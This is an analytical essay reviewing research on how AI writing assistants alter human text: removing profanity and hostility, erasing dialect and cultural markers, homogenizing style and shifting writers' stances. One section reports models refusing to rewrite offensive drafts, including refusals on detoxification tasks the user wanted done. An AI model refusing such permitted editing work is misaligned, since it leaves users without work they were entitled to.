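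The result depends heavily on the assistant. The simulation used Llama, the most aggressive rewriter of the four, and a receiver that had never seen polished text. The difference between the two groups would presumably be far smaller with Qwen3-14B, which kept 94% of the toxicity signal.

It's also debatable whether the 6% is a failure. The simulation scores the receiver against the toxicity of the draft, which only the writer saw. If the published comment is civil, the assistant has already removed the abuse that a platform would want to keep from its users. The ranking fails only if the platform wants to find hostile people, or if human readers still sense hostility in the polished comment that the receiver misses. Chen and Chen didn't test human readers. They also polished and scored each message on its own, although a remark that looks harmless in isolation may clearly insult the person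 it replies to.

Whether or not the edit was good for the forum, it leaves the corpus used to train later models with one fewer example of how people swear at each other.

### Why assistants soften

One explanation is that developers train assistants to be polite. After pretraining, they train the model further on people's judgments of which answers are better, and people seldom prefer the abusive one. Ferrara and colleagues think this training caused the softening they measured. That is plausible, but they didn't compare GPT-4o-mini with a version without this training.

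Other evidence is consistent with this. Back-translation, which uses software without this training, kept 92% of the toxicity signal despite changing a fifth of the text. Human translators don't soften by default either. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden, 2025) compared four collections of translated social media posts and found that the practice in all four was to translate open profanity into equivalent profanity. In three, translators were also supposed to spell out swear words that the original writer had masked with an asterisk. Nishimwe and colleagues expected only machines to replace "fucked up" with "made a mistake".

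Models may also be bad at writing rude text. In *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (Nguyen, Fu and colleagues, 2026), people and models wrote emails as the human resources officer of a fictional company. Some of the human emails were curt or dismissive. When models rewrote the human emails, they made the tone more formal and empathetic, and they changed the curtest emails most.

Nguyen and colleagues then asked one model, a 30-billion-weight version of Qwen 3, to make emails as cold and casual as possible. It failed until they gave it examples written by people. Its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step, was 39 for cold, casual human emails and 16 for other human emails. A model that gives wording such a low probability is unlikely to keep it in a full rewrite.

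Training can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-14B is also a trained assistant and it left some profanity in 74% of the messages that had it. The request matters at least as much as training. The table shows how much of the toxicity signal two models kept under each of the four requests in MEZZO.

| Request | Llama-3.1-8B: words changed | Llama-3.1-8B: toxicity retained | Qwen3-14B: words changed | Qwen3-14B: toxicity retained |
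|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix only the grammar | 6% | 98% | 3% | 100% |
| Polish, keeping the exact tone | 37% | 64% | 2% | 100% |
| Polish | 36% | 42% | 10% | 94% |
| Make it more professional | 63% | 28% | 29% | 60% |

The same Llama model, with the same training, kept 98% of the signal under one request and 28% under another. A request to fix the grammar removes little of the signal, at least for hostility. Asking for a more professional message implies removing the swearing, and even Qwen3-14B lost 40% of the signal under that request.

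"Polish" is the ambiguous case. Style guides advise against shouting in capitals, swearing, repeating exclamation marks and overusing words like "totally". People use the same forms to show anger. Chen and Chen found that the presence of profanity alone has a rank correlation of 0.46 with rated toxicity. A model that tidies a message's style will therefore remove much of its hostility, whether or not anyone wanted that.

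They also argue that a model can't remove carelessness while keeping hostility, because the two look the same in text. The results for the request to keep the tone partly support this. Qwen3-14B complied mainly by changing almost nothing. But Llama changed as much text as it did under the plain request and kept 64% of the signal instead of 42%, so it must have chosen its changes differently. Even a small model seems able to separate hostility from carelessness to some extent.

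### Newer and larger models

GPT-4o-mini and the four models in MEZZO are small, and most date from 2024, so they may not represent the assistants people use now. The best evidence on a recent one is a side result in *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026), which studies how models judge comments that address someone as "you". Yue and Vance asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to paraphrase comments from Civil Comments, the same archive MEZZO uses for toxicity, and to keep each one's meaning, tone and politeness.

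A second model, Claude Haiku 5.5, then judged both versions. Among comments that at least half of the human raters had called toxic, it flagged 74.0% of the originals and 70.2% of the paraphrases that kept the "you". With Sonnet as the judge, the figures were 78.8% and 76.4%. Most hostile comments apparently remain recognizably hostile after a current model rewords them.

This is weak evidence of what the same model does when someone just clicks "polish", because the model was told to keep the tone and Yue and Vance dropped any paraphrase that began with a refusal. Each flag is also yes-or-no, so a vicious comment could become merely rude and still count as toxic. Both judges come from the company that made the paraphrasing model, and no human rated the paraphrases.

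van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, did test ordinary requests on leading models of early 2026, although on personal stories and without measuring profanity or hostility. When he asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to improve a story, all three pushed its style in the same direction, but Gemini's average effect was 2.4 times as large as GPT-5.4's. Asking them to preserve the author's voice reduced the effect by about a third. If profanity follows the same pattern, the choice of assistant still matters a great deal, and a polite request to leave the tone alone helps only somewhat.

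Nobody seems to have published how often leading 2026 models remove profanity when asked simply to polish text. Measuring this would take little more than a set of public comments and a few thousand calls to each model, and the result would replace the weakest estimate in this part of the argument.

### When the assistant refuses

Models sometimes decline to rewrite offensive drafts. In MEZZO, Llama-3.1-8B declined to polish 7.5% of the comments in the toxicity set, nearly all of them at the hostile end, while the Qwen models declined at most 0.1% in any set. Llama's 42% retention excludes the comments it declined. If the refusal messages had replaced those comments, retention would have been 31%.

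Refusal rates depend on the task as well as the model. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had nine models improve tweets, a few of them offensive, on contested topics. The same Llama model refused only 0.56% of the time, while OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna refused 0.45% and its open-weight gpt-oss-20b refused 8.89%. The instructions to keep the user's voice and meaning may have reduced refusals. In MEZZO, Llama's refusals in the toxicity set fell from 7.5% to 1.1% when it was asked to preserve the tone.

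Models can refuse to rewrite offensive text even when the user wants the offensive content removed. *LLM in the Loop* (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to write non-toxic versions of toxic texts, choosing it over the larger GPT-4o because it refused less often in early trials. GPT-4o-mini still wouldn't rephrase some of the texts, and these had to be dropped from the dataset.

When Llama refuses to edit a comment for an ordinary forum, the writer can still post the original draft, swearing included. A refusal may therefore keep more rare language on the web than a successful edit would, particularly from the most hostile comments. Chen and Chen describe the refused writers as "silenced", which would be true on a platform where every message has to pass through the assistant.

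## What rewriting does to register and dialect

An assistant can make a comment less distinctive even when the comment contains no swearing. In the comment about the bridge, the assistant changed "gonna" to "going to" and "youse all" to "everyone here". There is fairly good evidence that rewriting makes texts more alike, but most of it comes from measures that barely change when a text loses a dialect word. Few studies count dialect forms before and after a rewrite, and the most direct one used only small models.

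### What diversity measures count

Homogenization means that texts by different writers become more alike, but many common measures of diversity describe the variety within a single text. The simplest is the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. The draft about the bridge has 18 words, all different, so its ratio is 1. The polished version has 20 words but repeats "the" and "was", so its ratio is 18/20, or 0.9. The repetition lowered the ratio, and the loss of slang did not affect it.

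The table shows what happens to several measures if an assistant changes one "youse" to "you" in a text that has no other "you".

| Measure | What it calculates | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | Different words divided by all words | None |
| Hapax legomena | Words that occur only once in the text | None |
| Shannon entropy | How unpredictable a text's words are, given how often it uses each | None |
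| Dependency length | Average distance between grammatically linked words | None |
| Vocabulary size | Different words in a whole corpus | Falls only if this was the last "youse" |
| Marker count | Uses of the dialect forms on a list | Falls by one |

Vocabulary is only one kind of diversity. Guo, Shang and Clavel, in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, treat word choice, sentence structure and meaning as separate dimensions.

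### How texts can improve and become more alike

The largest study of this is Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues' *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models* (2025), which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in August 2026. In one experiment, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrote 1,000 stories from a Reddit writing forum and 1,000 computer science abstracts, all from before ChatGPT. The twelve prompts ranged from a bare "Rephrase the following text" to requests for better grammar, plainer language or a more academic style.

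The researchers gave each text a complexity score by averaging five measures, the first four in the table and the Simpson index, which is based on the chance that two randomly chosen words are the same. They report that rewriting cut the variance of these scores, their average squared distance from the mean, by 21% to 50%.

That range slightly oversimplifies the results. The paper's main results cover two prompts, three models and two kinds of text, which makes twelve comparisons. Variance fell significantly in ten of them, by 18% to about 50%. It fell by 16% in another, which could be chance. In the last, Llama 3 increased the variance of the abstracts by 23% when the prompt asked for better syntax and grammar.

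A fall in variance is compatible with better writing. Suppose an assistant moves every text's score *x* a fraction *k* of the way towards a score *t* that the assistant tends to produce:

*x*′ = *x* + *k*(*t* − *x*)

The average also moves a fraction *k* of the way towards *t*, while the variance shrinks to (1 − *k*)² of its old value. If *t* is above the human average, the average score rises as the texts converge. Writers gain more the further they start below *t*, and those already at *t* gain nothing. Even a small *k* reduces the variance substantially. A *k* of about 0.11 cuts it by 21%, and a *k* of about 0.29 cuts it by 50%.

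So each writer may be right to accept the edit, even though the writers together end up sounding more alike. Whether anything valuable is lost depends on what kind of variation was removed. Chen and Chen point out that an editor makes a writer easier to read by removing variation that carries no information about the writer, and harder to read by removing variation that does.

### What a rewritten text reveals about its writer

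Sourati and colleagues tested this with texts by writers whose traits they knew from questionnaires or public records. They trained classifiers to guess the traits from the original texts, then ran the same classifiers on rewritten versions. The table below gives F1 scores, which fall with both missed cases and false alarms and reach 1 for a perfect classifier. The last column is calculated from the other three.

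| Trait | Texts | Original | Rewritten | Random guessing | Advantage over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | Speeches in the US Congress | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 85% |
| Party | Speeches in the US Congress | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 | 42% |
| Gender | Speeches in the US Congress | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 | 36% |
| Moral values | Facebook posts | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 | 52% |
| Empathy | Reactions to news articles | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 | 47% |
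| Personality | Student essays | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 | 39% |

The classifiers weren't much better than guessing on the original text, and rewriting lowered their scores by 5 to 9 points. That drop removed between a third and a half of their advantage over guessing for most traits, and nearly all of it for age.

These losses are upper limits because Sourati and colleagues did not retrain their classifiers on rewritten text, whereas Chen and Chen did retrain their receiver. Retraining could correct consistent errors, such as guessing too often that a writer was older.

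In the original student essays, the amount of swearing correlated with the writer's openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness, and all three correlations remained significant after rewriting. The correlation between openness and long words did not, perhaps because the models used longer words in everyone's essays.

Other clues that the paper counts as lost hardly changed. For example, the correlation between pronouns and extraversion fell only from 0.064 to 0.055, but that was enough to make it no longer statistically significant. The publisher's summary on Nature Asia (2026) lists this association among those that the models weakened.

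### Vocabulary and sentence structure

Rewriting doesn't always shrink vocabulary. In *Quantifying the Risks of LLM- and Tool-assisted Rephrasing to Linguistic Diversity*, Wang and Spitz (2025) rephrased 819 English paragraphs with four commercial writing assistants and six language models. The paragraphs came from eight domains, including news, speeches, instruction manuals and social media, and most were written before 2010. One of the researchers manually accepted every suggestion from the writing assistants.

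| Tool | Change in vocabulary, all texts | Change in vocabulary, social media posts |
|---|---|---|
| Grammarly | −0.7% | −0.2% |
| Wordtune | −7.2% | −6.2% |
| Quillbot | −2.8% | +2.1% |
| Rephrase | +0.6% | +0.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | −28.9% | −23.9% |
| Aya-23 | −19.9% | −15.7% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | −18.4% | −10.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | −2.4% | +5.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +4.5% | +11.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | +4.8% | +7.0% |

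The falls are large partly because Aya-23 shortened the texts by 25% on average, and a shorter text has room for fewer different words.

Gemini enlarged the vocabulary of all eight domains, in four of them by more than 11%, but the vocabulary of the whole collection grew by only 4.5%. This can happen if the model adds the same words everywhere. Suppose manuals and speeches each use 100 words and share none. If a model adds the same 10 words to both, each vocabulary grows by 10%, but the total grows only from 200 to 210, or 5%. Wang and Spitz conclude that the tools shift texts towards their own default vocabulary. If they are right, the registers become more alike even when the vocabulary of each one grows.

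A rewrite can have a larger vocabulary than the original and still drop many of the writer's words. Wang and Spitz measured the overlap between each original and its rewrite as the number of distinct words the two share, divided by the number found in either. Grammarly scored 0.90 and Wordtune 0.71, but every other tool scored below 0.6. If both versions have the same number of distinct words, a score of 0.6 means that the rewrite dropped a quarter of those in the original.

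Sentence structure also becomes less varied, at least when models write most of the text. Ju, Blix and Williams (*Domain Regeneration*, 2025) gave models the first 256 words of Wikipedia articles or the first 180 words of news articles and had them write the rest. For ELI5, drawn from a forum where people ask for simple explanations, the models got only the question. The researchers compared the models' texts with the human ones on reading level and four measures of grammatical complexity.

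Across the five measures and three domains, Llama's texts varied less than the human texts in 14 of 15 cases. The human texts had a long tail of unusually complex examples in 12 cases, and Llama's tail was shorter in 9 of those. These differences appeared even though the models had probably seen Wikipedia in training and Ju and colleagues used a setting that doesn't favour probable words beyond the model's own probabilities.

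The ELI5 comparison is the least closely matched, since the human texts averaged 1,047 words and those by Llama 3.3 only 311. The tail in this study consists of complicated sentences, so its loss is weak evidence about slang.

The later stages of training may cause the narrowing. In *Language models and language change*, Trott reviews an experiment in which people wrote essays with suggestions from one of two models. Essays written with InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained further on human feedback, were more alike than those written without help or with GPT-3, which hadn't had that training.

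### Has published writing changed?

The evidence from published text is weaker. From 2018, Sourati and colleagues tracked 318,490 Reddit stories, 379,583 articles from the local news site Patch and 80,238 abstracts. After ChatGPT's release, the complexity measures varied less in all three and their averages rose, as one would expect if assistants pull texts towards a common target.

Other causes could explain much of this. The abstracts were already becoming more alike before ChatGPT. At Patch, the variance dropped abruptly when ChatGPT came out, before many reporters could have adopted it. On Reddit, the share of AI text predicted declines in variance that came later, but the linear test used to show this estimates 41 coefficients from only 62 months of data.

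*Testing English News Articles for Lexical Homogenization* (Fitterer, Gangl and Ulbrich, 2025) found no decline in variety of vocabulary between about 33,000 news articles from 2018 and 29,000 from 2024. One measure averages the type-token ratio over every stretch of 50 words, so that long articles don't score lower just for being long. This average went from 0.880 to 0.881, a difference no larger than that between two halves of the same year's articles. Another measure, the average number of words before the running type-token ratio drops below 0.72, rose from 214 to 255, which means more variety. Words typical of language models, such as "delve", rose from 0.23% to 0.35% of the text.

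This doesn't contradict Sourati and colleagues, because Fitterer and colleagues measured variety within articles. If thousands of journalists began to draw on the same varied vocabulary, these scores would stay level or rise. The study is good evidence against the claim that AI has made the vocabulary of news articles less varied, but it can't show whether journalists sound more alike. Like the null result for style across the web, it also wouldn't reveal the loss of a few dialect words, which were rare in news articles to begin with.

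### Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English

Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026), in *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, compiled a list of 108 markers of Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English from the linguistic literature and found 624 uses of them in a collection of emails, social media posts and news articles. Five open models with 7 or 8 billion weights then rewrote the texts. One of the three prompts was "Make this text more professional & grammatically correct".

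| Kind of marker | Example | Removal rate with this prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness and social position | "Respected sir" becomes "Hello" | 71.5% |
| Grammar | "Discuss about" becomes "Discuss" | 56.3% |
| Vocabulary | "Revert back" becomes "Respond" | 37.1% |
| All markers | | 53.1% |

The paper's abstract gives a much lower figure, an average "identity erasure rate" of 10.26%. That average covers all three prompts, but the rate for the prompt in the table was only 11.56%, so the other prompts explain little of the gap. The average probably includes the many texts that had no marker to begin with. The 53.1% figure is the relevant one for whether rewriting erodes the rare language later models learn from.

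Navneet and colleagues expected politeness markers to be the most vulnerable, because what they convey about a relationship isn't part of a sentence's literal content. They may also be vulnerable because they are easier to replace. "Kindly" has an obvious standard equivalent in "please", whereas "chope", Singaporean for reserving a seat, has none as short.

Asking the models to preserve "cultural voice & regional expressions" reduced the average erasure rate by 29%. The choice of model mattered more, with average rates ranging from 3.5% for Qwen3-8B to 20.5% for Mistral-7B. But Qwen3-8B's output was also the least similar in meaning to the originals, which is odd for the model with the lowest erasure rate. Both results would follow if it quoted or discussed the message before rewriting it.

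Some of the collection's emails come from the Enron and Clinton archives, which are American, so it is unclear how many of the writers spoke the varieties in question.

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) studied suggestions made while people are still writing. They had 60 Indians and 58 Americans each write four short English texts, about a favourite food, a celebrity and a festival, and an email asking their boss for leave. GPT-4o offered 65 of the participants autocomplete suggestions of up to ten words. Suggested text made up 53% of the average Indian essay and 42% of the average American one.

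A classifier could tell Indian from American essays 90.6% of the time when people wrote without AI and 83.5% of the time when they wrote with it. For the emails alone, where people had no reason to mention cultural topics such as biryani or Christmas, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right for 55% of the emails written with AI.

This classifier was trained separately on the AI-assisted texts, unlike the ones that guessed personal traits, so a consistent shift in style can't explain the drop. The differences themselves had become harder to find, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the classifier had only 65 emails to learn from.

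Agarwal and colleagues also checked whether the AI had simply corrected Indian writers' grammar. It didn't reduce their errors significantly, or by more than it reduced the Americans'. It did raise the Indian writers' type-token ratio to the American level, so their essays used more varied vocabulary on average, but this difference between the two groups disappeared.

These forms drop out of chatbot replies as well as rewritten and autocompleted text. In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) studied ChatGPT's replies to messages in different varieties of English. The replies kept borrowed words from 14% of the Indian messages that had them and 4% of the Nigerian ones. Omitted articles, as in "I was research fellow", almost vanished. Like other LLM-generated text, such replies can make these forms a smaller share of the web without deleting any.

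How much of a writer's background survives depends on how heavy the edit is, as with hostility. *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (2026) follows an essay by a Hindi speaker through several corrections. A language model's grammar correction replaced "the way how to learn english" but kept the repeated "As we know", and a classifier still identified the writer's first language as Hindi. A heavier revision also cut back "As we know" and replaced literal phrases with idiomatic ones.

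### African American English

In African American English, "he be walking to school" means that he regularly walks to school. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) describes this "habitual be" as one of the dialect's systematic grammatical features. An assistant that corrects the sentence to "he is walking to school" changes its meaning as well as its dialect.

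The best recent evidence on African American English comes from a test of models' preferences rather than of how they rewrite drafts. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) used Gemini 3 Flash to translate 17,479 tweets in the dialect into standard American English. It then split both versions of each tweet in two and measured the probability that six open models assigned to each second half. All six gave the standard continuation a higher probability, even after a first half in dialect. The preference was strongest for sentences with constructions such as "ain't nobody", in which two negatives make one negative statement.

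The comparison probably overstates the preference, because people wrote the dialect versions and a model wrote the standard ones. Language models tend to assign high probability to model-written text in any dialect.

The researchers also asked the models directly which continuation fitted better. After a dialect opening, Phi-4 chose the standard continuation 60% of the time. Gemma-3 chose the dialect continuation 63% of the time, but only 43% of the time on a separate set of 2,000 pairs.

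Assistants tend toward standard wording, so they will probably remove some dialect from a draft, although having the draft in the prompt makes them more likely to keep it. Finding out which effect is stronger would require running the rewrites.

The same study suggests that the models have learned more about the dialect than their choices imply. The researchers used activation steering, which requires no further training. They calculated the typical difference between a model's internal activity on dialect and on standard text, then added it while the model ran. This raised the share of dialect openings for which the models chose the dialect continuation by 18 to 24 percentage points. Three native speakers compared steered and ordinary output for 200 openings and judged the steered version the better match for 73% of them and the ordinary version for 10%.

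### Can models put dialect back?

People can ask a model to write in a dialect it knows, which could add rare forms to the web, but the results are often caricatures. In *Generative AI and linguistic diversity in academic writing and publishing* (2026), scholars of World Englishes report that asking for Nigerian or Jamaican English produces text full of Nigerian Pidgin or Jamaican Creole, unlike the standard English that educated writers use in those countries. One of the scholars still sees this as a step towards visibility.

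*Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) criticizes an earlier tool that used a language model to convert text into African American English, because the tool overemphasized spellings such as "dat". *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* cites research in which speakers of the dialect rated chatbots lower the more dialect features the chatbots used.

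In *The Generator-Eraser Paradox*, Zaghouani (2026) argues that language models can both build and erode dialect resources, such as dictionaries and labelled collections of text. They can draft dictionary entries from real examples, sort large collections and propose labels for people to check. But they favour frequent forms, which usually belong to the prestige variety.

Arabic is a clear example of the problem because people speak regional dialects but do most formal writing in Modern Standard Arabic. A model rewriting a Tunisian text might replace the Tunisian future marker *besh* with the standard *sawfa*, or standardize spellings that reflect local pronunciation.

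Zaghouani calls the gradual replacement of dialect forms "prestige drift" and warns that it may be too small to notice in any single step. If each round of processing replaced a random 5% of the remaining dialect forms, about 60% would be left after ten rounds. The loss would level off sooner if only certain forms were likely to be replaced.

The paper has no experiments, so it doesn't show how fast such drift happens or whether it outweighs what the models contribute. It proposes ways to find out, such as counting a set of dialect markers in each new version of a resource. It also recommends that projects keep the original spelling, treat human text as the primary material, and label model-written text and store it separately. The open web doesn't separate the two, so a developer who collects Tunisian posts from it may also collect a model's imitations of them.

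## What rewriting does to stance and personal voice

The polished comment about the bridge still blames the council, but the writer seems to mind much less. Assistants don't always weaken opinions like this. They tend to hedge when given only a question, but often make a view sound firmer when someone has already stated it. The evidence that rewriting removes personal voice is more consistent.

### Neutral essays about money

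The best-known evidence of neutralization comes from Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*. They asked 100 native English speakers in the US to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Of these, 45 wrote without a language model and 55 had access to one. GPT-4o then labelled each essay as for, against or neutral. Neutral essays were 68.9% more common among people who used the model heavily than among those who wrote without one.

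That is a relative increase. If the published t-test compared neutral essays with all others, its results imply that about 42% of people without a model (19 of 45) and 72% of heavy users (19 of roughly 26) wrote neutral essays.

The researchers randomly assigned access to the model, but participants chose how much to use it. The main comparison excludes the other 29 or so people with access, who either ignored the model or only asked it for information. People with no firm view on money and happiness may be more willing to let a model write the essay, and might have written a neutral one anyway.

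A clean comparison would be between all 55 people with access to a model and the 45 without. If light users wrote neutral essays as often as people with no model, about 57% of essays would be neutral in the first group and 42% in the second. With only 100 people, a gap that size would occur by chance about one time in seven. So the study is decent evidence that essays written largely by a model are more often neutral, but weak evidence that giving people access to a model makes their essays neutral more often.

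Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them as people who wrote alone.

Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, found a much smaller rise in neutrality when models wrote without any human input. They gave five leading models the questions from 97 *New York Times* debates that had a clear yes and no side. Of the models' essays, 9.4% were neutral, as were 7.2% of the human ones. The essays differed more in strength, with 63.4% of the models' essays taking a strong position, compared with 76.1% of the human ones. The newspaper invited its contributors, presumably because they had something definite to say, so the gap between models and ordinary writers may be smaller.

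Models also repeated each other's arguments. Across the 195 debates in the study, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4% of the models'. In a debate about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended basic hygiene without the anxiety, but only two of the nine human writers did. Other human writers discussed religious purification or how different cultures define hygiene.

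When Kim and colleagues asked the five models for answers as varied as possible, the models together reproduced 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made, but only 67.8% of the rarer arguments that just one person had made.

### Editing essays on self-driving cars

Those results are about text that models mostly or entirely wrote. To study editing, Abdulhai and colleagues used 86 essays on self-driving cars from a dataset collected in 2021, which includes each writer's first draft, an expert's comments, and the writer's own revision. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku revised the same first drafts, so the human revisions provide a baseline for how much people change their own drafts.

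One of the measures was Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares how often two texts use each word. It is zero if they use the same words in the same proportions, and it reaches its maximum if they have no words in common.

| Change from the first draft | Writers' own revisions | Models, general revision | Models, "minimal" revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | Usually under 5% | −40% to −60% | −31% to −56% |
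| Adjectives | Usually under 5% | +57% to +90% | +40% to +87% |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.476 | 0.570 |

(The divergences are for revisions that took the expert's comments into account.)

Claude changed the vocabulary least of the three models in a general revision. GPT-5 mini's divergence was nearly three times the human level.

The large changes in the "minimal" edit condition are less alarming than they look, because its prompt, "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", called for a full rewrite, not minimal edits. That probably explains why Claude changed more of the vocabulary in this condition than in a general revision.

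The request to revise for grammar is a better test of light editing. Abdulhai and colleagues give examples where even this request led models to change an essay's conclusion, but the edits were much smaller on average. The researchers represented each essay's meaning as numbers and measured how far editing shifted them. For Gemini and GPT-5 mini, grammar edits shifted essays at most about a fifth as far as "minimal" rewrites did. Similarly, a request to fix only the grammar left nearly all of the hostility signal in place.

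### Neutral, or just the same?

An assistant can pull every essay towards the same position, and that position may not be neutral. If it pulls them towards mild support for self-driving cars, strongly opposed essays become mildly opposed, undecided essays become mildly supportive, and enthusiastic essays become a little less enthusiastic.

Something like this may have happened to the essays. The models moved nearly all of them in the same direction, while the writers' own revisions moved them in many directions. Abdulhai and colleagues interpret the models' shift as a move towards support for self-driving cars, and in one of their examples the model removed the drawbacks that the writer had listed. But they give only examples, with no count of how many essays changed sides. The numbers that represent an essay's meaning also partly reflect its style, so some of the shared shift could be greater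 formality.

Other results show a similar lean. In the newspaper debates, models supported the proposition in 56.1% of essays and human writers in 49.7%. Abdulhai and colleagues examined about 18,000 peer reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, choosing papers that had one review by a person and one that a detector classed as fully AI-generated. The AI reviews gave an average score of 4.43 out of 10, against 4.13 for the human ones. (The paper's abstract gives the difference as a full point and its results section as 10%, but the averages differ by 0.3 points, or 7%.) Differences in paper quality can't explain the gap, because both reviews were of the same paper, but reviewers who use AI may themselves be more lenient.

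In the edited essays, words that a standard emotion dictionary lists as positive became 37% to 54% more common, which fits the cheerful tone of AI pages across the web. Negative words also became 24% to 38% more common. Part of both increases may come from the change in grammar, since cutting pronouns and adding adjectives can raise the share of words that appear in an emotion dictionary. The dictionary also counts "dangerous" the same way whether it expresses fear or just describes a road.

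### When the model knows the writer's opinion

A much larger study found that AI makes writers seem more opinionated. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults each rate their agreement with three political proposals, such as mandatory COVID-19 vaccination, list their reasons and write a paragraph on each. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then wrote a paragraph from the rating, the reasons or the writer's full paragraph. Writers could edit the result until it reflected their opinion, but they edited only 23% of the time. About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved.

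On scales from 0 to 100, the AI versions made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme, 7.8 points more confident and 9.6 points more optimistic, but 3.7 points less angry. A model can evidently strengthen an opinion while reducing its anger, so a drop in hostility doesn't show that the stance has weakened.

Writers still became more alike, as in the studies of style, but here they did so by coming across as more confident. People whose own paragraphs made them seem unusually unsure gained 18.3 points in perceived confidence, while those who already seemed very confident gained only 2.6.

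The effect on edited drafts is smaller than these averages. Across 20 rating scales, the average change was 10.5 points when the model had only the writer's agreement rating, 6.0 when it improved a full paragraph and 4.8 when it rewrote one.

The apparent conflict with the essays on money probably comes from differences in what the models were told. Röttger and colleagues always gave the model the writer's position, whereas people writing about money and happiness could ask for an essay without stating theirs. On the web, someone who has a model polish an angry comment is closer to the first case, while someone who asks a chatbot for a comment about the bridge without mentioning their anger is closer to the second.

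Telling the model to leave the opinion alone doesn't seem to help much. In a follow-up where models worked from the writers' reasons, the increase in extremity was 7.4 points without an instruction to preserve the stance and 6.2 with one, a difference that could be due to chance. Generating several versions and picking the one that a trained model predicted would be closest to the writer's stance cut the increase to 3.4 points. But writers then preferred the AI version to their own 48.8% of the time, down from 58.9%, perhaps because the chosen versions also made them seem less confident and less clear.

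### Stories from a greater distance

Personal stories lose voice in a different way. Van Nuenen asked the three leading models to improve 300 stories, including Reddit posts and transcripts of people talking about their lives. Contractions fell by 31.4% and first-person pronouns by 8.6%.

That loss is much smaller than the 40% to 60% fall in pronouns in the essays on self-driving cars, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the essay count covers every pronoun, including "it" and "they". The kind of text also matters, because a writer can cut "I think" from an essay and keep the argument, but can't tell the story of their own breakup without "I".

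The narrators also seemed more distant from what had happened to them. The rewritten stories had fewer clauses about actions and perceptions, such as "I walked" or "I saw", and more phrases like "looking back". Causal words such as "because" became rarer, and abstract nouns such as "realization" became more common. These changes were small to medium, at about 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations. In one story about a breakup, GPT-5.4 kept the statement that the writer was "absolutely broken" but expanded "I can't stop crying" to "I cannot stop crying", which still expresses despair but no longer sounds like someone writing while in tears.

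Asking the models to preserve the author's voice helped with some features more than others. Contractions hardly fell on average, and the rise in emotional words was about 55% smaller, but the loss of first-person pronouns was only 10% to 15% smaller. Van Nuenen suggests that users have more control over what a model adds than over what it removes. Even with this instruction, though, Claude added "Something inside me shifted" to a plain account of messaging a stranger online.

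He also tested whether software could match each rewritten story to its original using features such as word length and letter patterns. It succeeded for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's versions, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's, while guessing would succeed 0.3% of the time. The study has no human editors for comparison, so it is unclear how much of this change any thorough edit would cause. It also did not test whether readers notice the difference.

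Writers can restore some of their voice by editing a model's draft, but less than they think. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 81 people edited model-written drafts for tasks where they cared about personal style. Their edits brought the drafts closer to their usual writing. The edited drafts were still closer to the model's style than to the participants' own, though participants often felt that the text represented them.

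### What a later model might not learn

If many people use language models to polish their complaints, later crawls will contain fewer furious comments about councils and more disappointed ones. A model trained on those crawls might underestimate how strongly people feel, or write milder opinions. For moderation, misreading strong opinions would matter more, for example if the model took sarcastic praise of an attack as sincere.

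Some evidence suggests that the opinions in a corpus affect the model trained on it. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) compared the stances on several policy issues in pretraining documents with those of a model that had only been pretrained, and found a correlation of 0.92 (confidence interval 0.62 to 0.99). First-person text may be especially informative, since *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) found that models can pick up a belief from reactions to events.

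*Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, by Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), comes closest to testing the whole loop. They repeatedly trained small models on a mix of tweets by US senators and tweets by earlier models. Over the generations, the models wrote fewer extreme tweets on both sides and more neutral ones, while the share of moderate tweets stayed about the same. Here too there was a common direction, as the models' tweets ended up leaning left when the senators' tweets leaned moderately to the right.

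In this experiment, models composed new tweets rather than editing human ones. Kovač and colleagues also measured what the models wrote, which is a poor guide to what they had learned, because a model can learn about opinions that seldom appear in its output. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) found that, when asked directly, models with further training after pretraining give well-calibrated estimates of how economic opinions are distributed.

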